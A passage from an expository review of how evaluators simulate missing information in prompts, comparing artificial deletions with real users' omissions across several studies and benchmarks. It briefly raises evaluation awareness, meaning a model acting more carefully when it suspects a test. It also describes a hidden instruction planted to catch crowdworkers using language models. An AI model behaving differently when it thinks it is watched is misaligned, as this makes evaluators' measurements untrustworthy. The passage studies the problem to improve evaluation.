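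A cut is weak evidence that a prompt is a test, because real messages can be incomplete too. Davis describes VizWiz, a collection of spoken questions from blind people about photographs they had taken. Many of the questions are missing their first word or two because the recording started late.

Matched pairs may not remove the problem, even though a model that recognises a benchmark should recognise it in both versions. A model that suspects a test may take more care, and extra care leads to more questions mainly where something is missing. It would then ask more questions on the cut prompts and hardly any more on the complete ones. The evaluator would conclude that the model is good at noticing gaps, though it might be less careful with customers.

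### A test for reliance on artifacts

The most convincing control keeps the wording identical and changes whether the assistant needs more information. The shop example allows this, because "Please refund my order" is a complete request from a customer with one refundable order and an incomplete one from a customer with three. Both accounts should list three orders, with two already refunded in the first case, so that the accounts look alike. The evaluator sends each customer's assistant a natural message and a clumsily cut one. With invented results, the rates of asking might be:

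| Message | One refundable order | Three refundable orders |
|---|---|---|
| "Please refund my order to my Visa ending in 0932" | 5% | 40% |
| "Please refund order to my Visa ending in 0932" | 25% | 75% |

Within a row the message is the same, so the rise from left to right is a response to the gap. Within a column the account is the same, so the rise from top to bottom is a response to the broken wording. This assistant asks 20 points more often about the broken message even when only one order could be meant. The broken wording also makes a real gap easier to notice:

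extra help from the trace = (75 − 25) − (40 − 5) = 15 points

If the assistant asked about the original message 5% of the time, an ordinary removal test would show a rise of 70 points, twice the 35-point rise from the natural message.

Unlike a placebo edit, this design doesn't require a second edit exactly as damaging as the cut, but it does need plenty of data. With 200 separate customers in each cell, the 95% confidence interval for the 15 points would run from about 4 to 26.

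In a mathematics problem, an evaluator can add a clause that keeps the same form whether or not it supplies the missing fact. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) includes a problem that asks for a total in dollars but gives no price. With "Given that Jones was born in Ohio" in front of the question, the model replied that it couldn't determine the total. With "Given that Jones sells each of them for $3", it answered 42. The $3 price was invented to show that models accept made-up facts, whereas an artifact test would restore the real price.

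The same four cells can provide evidence on each of the claims:

- **Detectable difference:** train a classifier on the wording alone to tell natural messages from broken ones, and test it on new tasks. It should use word order as well as word counts, and both versions of a task must stay on the same side of the split, or the near-identical twins will distort the score as they did with SUM.
- **Internal representation:** train a probe on the natural messages to tell one refundable order from three, then apply it to the broken message with one order. If the probe reports a gap, the model's representation of missing information is mixed up with its representation of bad wording.
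- **Use:** compare the rates of asking down each column, and decide in advance how large a difference counts as reliance on the trace.
- **Suspicion of a test:** count how often the model's reasoning mentions a test in each cell. A higher count for broken messages would tie evaluation awareness to cutting, but a count of zero wouldn't rule it out, because a model may not write everything down.

If a developer trained the model on cut prompts, the evaluator should repeat the experiment with a way of removing information that the training didn't use. If the model asks for a deleted order number but not for one replaced with a vague phrase such as "that order", it has probably learned what deletions look like.

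## How artificial omissions compare with those of real users

An evaluator who deletes the order number "4417" from a refund request chooses what goes missing. When a real customer leaves out her order number, she has her own reason, which affects how the assistant should respond.

### Why people leave things out

Pranav M R and colleagues, who train an assistant to ask questions before it generates an image, write that people's omissions "are not random". People often leave out what seems obvious to them, even if the assistant could reasonably read the request in several ways. For example, a customer who has just unpacked a broken kettle may write "my order" without remembering that she placed two others last month.

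Some users may leave out a fact because they can't tell that it's relevant. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) makes this point about people who use AI in place of a lawyer, and Huang and colleagues make it about users in general, who can rarely know what the model lacks. A missing fact is harder to spot than an ambiguity, because nothing in the wording of the request points to it.

Wen and colleagues note that people turn to research agents for questions they can't easily answer themselves, so they may also not know the field well enough to word the question precisely.

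The right reply depends on why the customer left the information out. If it was obvious, the assistant can often guess it, and a question would only annoy her. If she doesn't know that the purchase date matters, the assistant has to ask for it specifically. If she doesn't know what the broken part is called, the assistant should ask where it is.

Evaluators usually choose which details to remove based on the damage their absence will do. Pu and colleagues prioritise details that are important and hard to guess, while Pranav M R and colleagues select details at random but favour those that matter most to the picture. Someone who leaves out the obvious does roughly the opposite, omitting what they expect the listener to fill in. Damaging cuts are useful for testing whether a model notices serious gaps, but they provide little evidence of how often ordinary gaps cause harm.

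### When the omission is itself a clue

Statisticians have a similar problem with incomplete data. In *Inference and Missing Data*, Rubin (1976) worked out when an analyst can ignore the process that caused the missing values. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* describes the three categories in Rubin's theory.

Data are missing completely at random if every value has the same chance of being missing. They are missing at random, a confusingly similar name, if the chance depends only on things the analyst can see. For example, customers using the shop's phone app might leave out their card details more often than customers on its website, and the assistant can see which of the two a customer is using. Data are missing not at random if the chance depends on the missing value itself, as when a customer doesn't name her card because it's the one she always uses. If M records what is missing, D is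 all the data and D_obs is the part the analyst can see, then

missing completely at random: P(M | D) = P(M)

missing at random: P(M | D) = P(M | D_obs)

missing not at random: P(M | D) also depends on the unseen part of D

The third category causes trouble for removal tests. Suppose 1,000 customers ask for refunds, 800 to their usual card and 200 to a different one. Of those who want the usual card, 70% don't mention it. Of those who want a different card, only 10% forget to say so. An evaluator then takes the messages that do name a card and deletes the card from each one:

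| Messages | Usual card | Different card | Share wanting a different card |
|---|---|---|---|
| All customers | 800 | 200 | 20% |
| Customer left the card out | 560 | 20 | 3% |
| Customer named the card, evaluator deleted it | 240 | 180 | 43% |

An assistant that assumes the usual card would be wrong for 3% of the customers who really didn't say which card they had, but for 43% in the removal test. The evaluator deleted the card from every complete message, so the deletion itself favoured neither card. The bias comes from the customers' own choices about what to mention. Those with an unusual card were more likely to mention it, so they are overrepresented among the complete messages.

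Artificial omissions can also understate how often a model will be wrong. A tenant who knows about a legal deadline and has met it will probably give the date. If she doesn't give one, she is more likely to have missed the deadline, so a model that assumes she met it would be wrong more often with real tenants than in a test that deletes dates at random.

A shop could correct for this by weighting its test cases to match the real omissions, because it usually learns eventually which card each customer meant. Evaluators who build tests from public benchmarks have no records of what real users meant.

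### Omissions copied from researchers

Wen and colleagues based their removal operators on what real users had left out of their questions. For two weeks, three junior researchers in electrical engineering, computer science and construction science put questions from their own work to DR Tulu, a research agent. If a report wasn't what they wanted, they rewrote the question and tried again until they were satisfied. The agent couldn't hold a conversation, so each attempt had to be a complete question.

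This produced 203 pairs of first and final questions. In 176, the final question contained information that the first lacked. Two members of Wen's team went through the pairs independently, then agreed on three categories of missing information. Scope, such as a period, place or population, was missing from 45% of the first questions. Precise terminology was missing from 37%, and preferences about the answer, such as criteria or format, from 33%. About a fifth of the questions lacked more than one of these.

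Three people are too few to generalize the percentages to other users. The method also misses harmless omissions, because the researchers shared only conversations in which the first answer had disappointed them. And some of the "missing" information may be things they learned from the first report. For example, if a researcher first learned of a technique from the report and then asked about it by name, she couldn't have included that name in her first question.

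Wen and colleagues then had GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, remove the same kinds of information from questions in three research benchmarks, and checked every result by hand. They revised 6% to sound more natural and 8% because the technical terms were still too clear. The resulting test suite, Underspec-DR, has the same kinds of omission as the researchers' questions, but not at the same rates. Preferences were missing from a third of the researchers' first questions, but only 27 of the 500 questions from ResearchQA, one of the benchmarks, stated a preference that could be removed.

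They gave the questions to DR Tulu, to Tongyi DeepResearch and to GPT-5.4 (which OpenAI has since replaced) with search tools. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored each report from 0 to 1 on how well it covered what the complete question called for:

| Benchmark | Agent | Complete | No preferences | No scope | Vague terms | All details removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchQA | DR Tulu | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
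| ResearchQA | GPT-5.4 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| ResearchQA | Tongyi | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| ScholarQA-Bench | DR Tulu | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| ScholarQA-Bench | GPT-5.4 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| ScholarQA-Bench | Tongyi | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| DeepResearch Bench | DR Tulu | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| DeepResearch Bench | GPT-5.4 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
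| DeepResearch Bench | Tongyi | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.26 |

Each edit applies only to questions that contain the relevant kind of detail, so subtracting one column from another gives a rough estimate of an edit's effect. In paired comparisons, Wen and colleagues found a significant loss in seven of the nine rows for scope, seven for terminology and four for preferences.

The combined edit, shown in the last column, had the largest effect and is probably the least realistic. On ResearchQA, the three separate edits produced 539 questions and the combined edit produced 499. If every question in the combined set had at least one kind of detail to remove, as the method requires, no more than 40 can have had two or three. The combined edit should then have lowered scores only slightly more than the separate ones did, but scores fell by more than half. The likely cause is the combined edit's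 instruction to the rewriting model to remove "all the important details". That goes well beyond the omissions in the researchers' conversations, most of which were of a single kind.

In individual examples, the effect depended on which detail was removed or made vaguer. One question was about using an inhaled drug to treat bleeding after a tonsillectomy. When the tonsillectomy was left out, DR Tulu wrote mostly about people coughing up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Removing "moderate-to-severe" from a question about eczema changed nothing, because the report covered severe cases anyway. In a question about purifying biogas, replacing "sodium hydroxide" with "a base" and "zeolite" with "a mineral adsorbent" raised the score from 0.59 to 0.84, though a single example could easily be due to chance.

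Another example shows how an artificial omission can differ from a real user's. The original question was about the nets that a fungus called *Duddingtonia flagrans* uses to trap its prey. The edited version was about trapping nets in "a fungus", and the score fell from 0.75 to 0.25. Someone who had forgotten the name would more likely write "that fungus that catches worms". People who lack a word tend to describe the thing, and a description gives a search engine more information than the category alone.

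### How the research agents responded

Wen and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 mini sort the agents' responses to the incomplete questions into three groups: the agent asked for clarification, stated an assumption and carried on, or showed no sign of noticing a gap. Its labels agreed closely with their own on a sample of 192. These are the ranges across the three benchmarks for the questions with all details removed:

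| Agent | Asked | Stated an assumption | Noticed nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 0.2–1.0% | 12.6–51.0% | 48.0–87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.6–18.1% | 7.6–32.6% | 54.7–74.3% |
| Tongyi | 0.5–2.0% | 6.0–18.0% | 80.0–92.8% |

When only one kind of detail was missing, GPT-5.4 asked at most 9.5% of the time, Tongyi at most 4.4% and DR Tulu at most 0.4%. Wen and colleagues don't give the same rates for the complete questions, so we can't tell how many of the stated assumptions resulted from removing details. An agent may begin every report on a broad subject by stating how it interpreted the question, even when nothing has been removed.

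In three of the four kinds of incomplete question, agents that stated an assumption lost more of their score than agents that didn't notice the gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that the overlooked gaps may have been the mild ones, where the obvious reading was correct, so the result doesn't mean that stating assumptions makes reports worse.

The agents also took fewer of their search terms from the user's question. More of the terms did not appear in the question, earlier searches or the documents they had found, which suggests that the agents filled in the missing information from memory. They jumped between aspects of a subject more often and narrowed their searches less.

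### Whether the edited questions pass as human

To check whether their edited questions resembled real ones, Wen and colleagues applied the same edits to the researchers' 176 final questions. They paired each of the 486 results with the researcher's own first question and asked GPT-4o which one an AI had written. GPT-4o was right 58% of the time, and 54% when they repeated the test with the order shuffled. Guessing would give 50%, so they conclude that the edited questions are reasonably similar to natural ones.

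If the 486 trials were independent, the standard error would be

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 486) ≈ 0.023

or 2.3 percentage points. The first result is then about 3.5 standard errors above chance, too far to put down to luck, and the second is about 1.8. But the trials weren't independent, because each researcher's question appeared in two or three of them on average. In the worst case, there are really only 176 separate trials and the standard error is 3.8 points. Then 58% is just over two standard errors above chance, and 54% is about one. The judge probably could tell the difference, but only slightly.

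A stronger judge might do much better than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024 and was given no labelled examples of the two kinds of question. A classifier trained on some of the pairs and tested on others would be a tougher check. The test also provides little evidence about benchmark questions, because people wrote the 176 questions in the course of real work, while a polished benchmark question remains polished after a detail is removed.

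The bigger limitation is that the test checks whether a question sounds human more than whether it leaves out what real users leave out. Suppose a model edits a refund request to sound like a hurried customer and removes the order number, when hurried customers actually give the order number and forget to mention the card. The request would fool the judge even though it omits the wrong detail. Questions written by people can have unnatural omissions too, since people were told to make the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 unanswerable.

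Wen and colleagues could make a better comparison using the 176 pairs they already have. For each pair, they could list what the researcher left out and what the edit removed, then count how often the two lists match.

### Natural and artificial software reports

Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared the contents of Ambig-SWE's GPT-4o summaries with those of real issues that experts had marked as underspecified. They used an automatic method for finding traits that are more common in one collection of texts than in another.

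The real issues contained more code, error messages and references to particular files and lines than GPT-4o's summaries did. They also had more instructions for reproducing the fault, more links, and more conversational fragments such as unfinished sentences. No trait was more common in the summaries, so GPT-4o had removed material without adding a style of its own that this method could detect.

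Vijayvargiya and colleagues argue that the links and the conversational style may not matter, because the agents can't open links anyway. That seems fair, but the error messages are a different matter. In the later ranking by Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, information about the error had more influence on an agent's success than any other category. A typical vague report from a real user therefore gives the agent more help than one of these summaries, so Ambig-SWE probably overstates how much vagueness hurts. (Some real reports were just as bare as the summaries.)

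Gaps may still be harder to notice in real reports. A short, abstract summary should look incomplete, but a long message with a pasted error and three lines of code looks thorough even if it leaves out what the program should do instead.

### Starting with real vague questions

In *What Users Leave Unsaid*, Choi, Son and colleagues (2026) reversed the truncation method by collecting real vague questions and adding the missing details. The questions came from Korean online communities, where people had posted a picture with a question such as "How do I remove this?" The researchers kept 653 of the 86,052 questions they started with. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle also added missing details, but to questions from standard test sets.

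Choi and colleagues favoured questions with an answer that the asker had accepted or that had attracted a lot of engagement, so that they would have some record of what each asker meant. A language model turned each answer into a scoring checklist, which Korean annotators then corrected.

GPT-5.1 then rewrote every question to state what the original had left implicit. One person had asked whether there were more than "those 3 baby dragons", and the rewritten question names the game, *Genshin Impact*, and the quest. Three annotators checked the rewrites against the pictures. Choi and colleagues also ran a pilot with 100 English questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The scores are percentages:

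| Model | Korean, original | Korean, rewritten | Gain in Korean | Gain in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.0 | 57.6 | 9.6 | 4.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.5 | 56.7 | 8.1 | 6.0 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 45.2 | 53.0 | 7.8 | 6.6 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 21.2 | 43.0 | 21.7 | 3.2 |

The four models date from 2025, and newer ones have replaced them. Choi and colleagues conclude that vague questions hurt small models most. This holds for the Korean questions, but in English the smallest model, GPT-5 Nano, gained least from clearer questions. Perhaps a small model can fill in gaps about as well as a large one in a language and culture it knows well. With 100 questions, the English differences could also be due to chance.

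The gains didn't come only from supplying missing information. The rewriting model had instructions to describe the picture, but the tested models had the picture too. Anyone who knew the game could see which dragons the person meant, so that information was already in the prompt. Many of these questions were complete for a reader who understood the image, and the rewrite helped by interpreting the image for the model.

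The rewriting model could also search the web to check names, and the annotators did further searches to correct its mistakes. The rewritten questions therefore already contained search results that people had checked, which affects one of the main findings. GPT-5 scored 55.6 on the original questions with web search and 57.6 on the rewritten ones without it, and Choi and colleagues conclude from this that search can't make up for a vague question. But the comparison is closer to one between GPT-5 searching for itself and GPT-5 being given those results.

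Their point about search terms still holds, because a question like "How do I do this?" contains no useful terms for a text search. GPT-5 did best, at 59.7, when it had both a rewritten question and web search.

The selection of questions probably inflated the gains as well. Choi and colleagues discarded the 87.6% of questions left at that stage that three older models could answer well. Many of these may have been just as vague, but with gaps the models could easily fill. The gains of 8 to 22 points therefore apply to difficult vague questions rather than the average vague question on a Korean forum.

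### Training on redacted requests

Artificial omissions might be useful for training even if they differ from real ones. Pranav M R and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with simulated users. The model received a reward for each withheld detail that appeared in its final description of the picture.

On new requests, with one question allowed per withheld detail, the trained model recovered 78.2% of the details, compared with 27.7% before training. With no questions allowed, it recovered 13.6%, compared with 14.8% before training, so training had made it better at asking questions but not at guessing the missing details.

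They then ran a preregistered study with 76 people and 456 rounds. In each round, a participant looked at a photograph, wrote a request for an image like it, and answered as many of the assistant's questions as they wanted, up to 15. The participants themselves left out whatever was missing from these requests, and nobody deleted anything afterward.

| Average per round | Untrained model | Trained model |
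|---|---|---|
| Gain in similarity, description | 0.018 | 0.035 |
| Gain in similarity, image | 0.009 | 0.016 |
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in the conversation | 195 | 267 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |

The similarity scores measure how closely the first request, the final description, and the images made from them match the original. The trained assistant produced about twice the improvement with fewer questions, though each question and answer was longer. Its advantage was clear when people answered three to five questions and not significant when they answered none or one, which suggests that the advantage came from the questions. Both gains are small in absolute terms. Identical images would score 1, so an extra 0.007 may be hard to see.

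This is good evidence that an assistant can learn from artificial gaps and then help people with real ones, but weaker evidence that the two kinds of gap are alike. The only comparison was with an untrained model, and practice at asking specific questions could help no matter which details were left out in training. To find out whether realism matters, researchers would have to train a second assistant on omissions copied from real users and compare the two.

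The participants also had the photograph in front of them throughout, so they could answer almost any question about it. They left things out because describing a whole picture is tedious or because a detail seemed unimportant. The study doesn't show how well the assistant would do with someone who lacks the right word or hasn't yet decided what they want. Pranav M R and colleagues acknowledge that people's preferences are often less settled than in this setup.

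The simulated users also stopped answering at points unrelated to how the conversation was going. The real users stopped sooner with the better assistant, perhaps because they felt they had already told it what mattered.

### Where cutting a prompt short is realistic

Truncation is a poor imitation of most omissions, since few people press send in the middle of a sentence. It does imitate interruptions well, and these, like forgotten attachments, leave the rest of the message as the person intended it.

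Voice assistants often treat a pause as the end of a request. Addlesee and Damonte (2023), in *Understanding and Answering Incomplete Questions*, point out that this affects everyone, but particularly people with dementia, who pause more often mid-sentence while searching for a word. The researchers built a collection of 21,000 interrupted questions by cutting complete ones short. They decided against cutting at random because speakers tend to pause just before a name. "What is the smallest mountain in Europe?" therefore became "What is the smallest mountain in".

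Only questions that ended in a name or a similar final condition were cut, partly because an earlier pause can leave too little to work with. This makes the task easier than handling real interruptions, because exactly one thing is missing and it always belongs at the end.

They compared a system that asks for the missing part ("in where?") with language models that guess it:

| System | All test questions answered correctly | The 197 questions people had asked |
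|---|---|---|
| Given the complete question | 46.4% | 31.0% |
| Asks for the missing part | 45.6% | 25.4% |
| Guesses the missing part | 15.5% | 18.3% |

Asking recovered nearly everything on the full test set, but most of that set came from templates and includes questions few people would ask. On the questions from people, asking lost 5.6 points, and its lead over guessing was much smaller. The guesses came from T5, a very old language model, and many were arbitrary. For example, T5 completed "Who wrote" with *The Great Gatsby* when the original question was about Harry Potter. A modern model would guess more fluently, but no model can determine from "Who wrote" alone which book the speaker had in mind.

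People mostly reply to an interrupted question with a few words. Addlesee, Lemon and Eshghi (2024), in *Clarifying Completions*, collected 3,000 human replies to 250 such questions. About 41% repeated the last few words and added a question word, as in "Zipcode of where?", and 35% were full sentences. The researchers hid an instruction on the task page that only a language model would follow. It showed that workers had used a language model for at least 32.3% of the submitted replies, which the researchers discarded. GPT-4, the strongest model they tested, used a question word in only 26% of its replies when given the interrupted question alone. After it saw nine example replies, it always used a question word, and nearly always one that people had also used, so it could evidently work out what kind of thing was missing.

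Noise interrupts speech differently from pauses to find a word. Addlesee and Damonte (2023), in *Understanding Disrupted Sentences Using Underspecified Abstract Meaning Representation*, mention barking dogs, passing sirens and slamming doors. A slamming door is as likely to cover one word as another, so the lost word is missing completely at random in Rubin's sense, and a random cut is a reasonable imitation. A pause depends on the word, because people hesitate more over names they find hard to remember. Evaluators can imitate noise by cutting at random and pauses by cutting just before such names.

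In a text chat, people often spread one request over several messages. *"Wait, I'm Still Talking!"* (2020) and *Predict-then-Decide* (2020) describe systems that predict what the user and the system might each say next, then use those predictions to decide whether to answer now or wait for another message. An evaluator can truncate this kind of request by cutting between messages, which usually leaves whole sentences.

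Most removal tests can't reward a model for waiting, because the rest of the message never arrives. *DuplexAct* (2026) does reward waiting. It tests speech models that can listen and talk at the same time, and requires them to stay quiet while the user pauses, apart from remarks of up to three words such as "mm-hm". A separate score measures whether the model's later reply takes account of what the user went on to say.

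An evaluator could do the same in a text chat by sending the two halves of a request a few seconds apart. A customer might write "Please refund order 4417" and then "to my Visa, not the Mastercard". The first message looks complete, but an assistant that acts on it immediately may refund the Mastercard before the second arrives.
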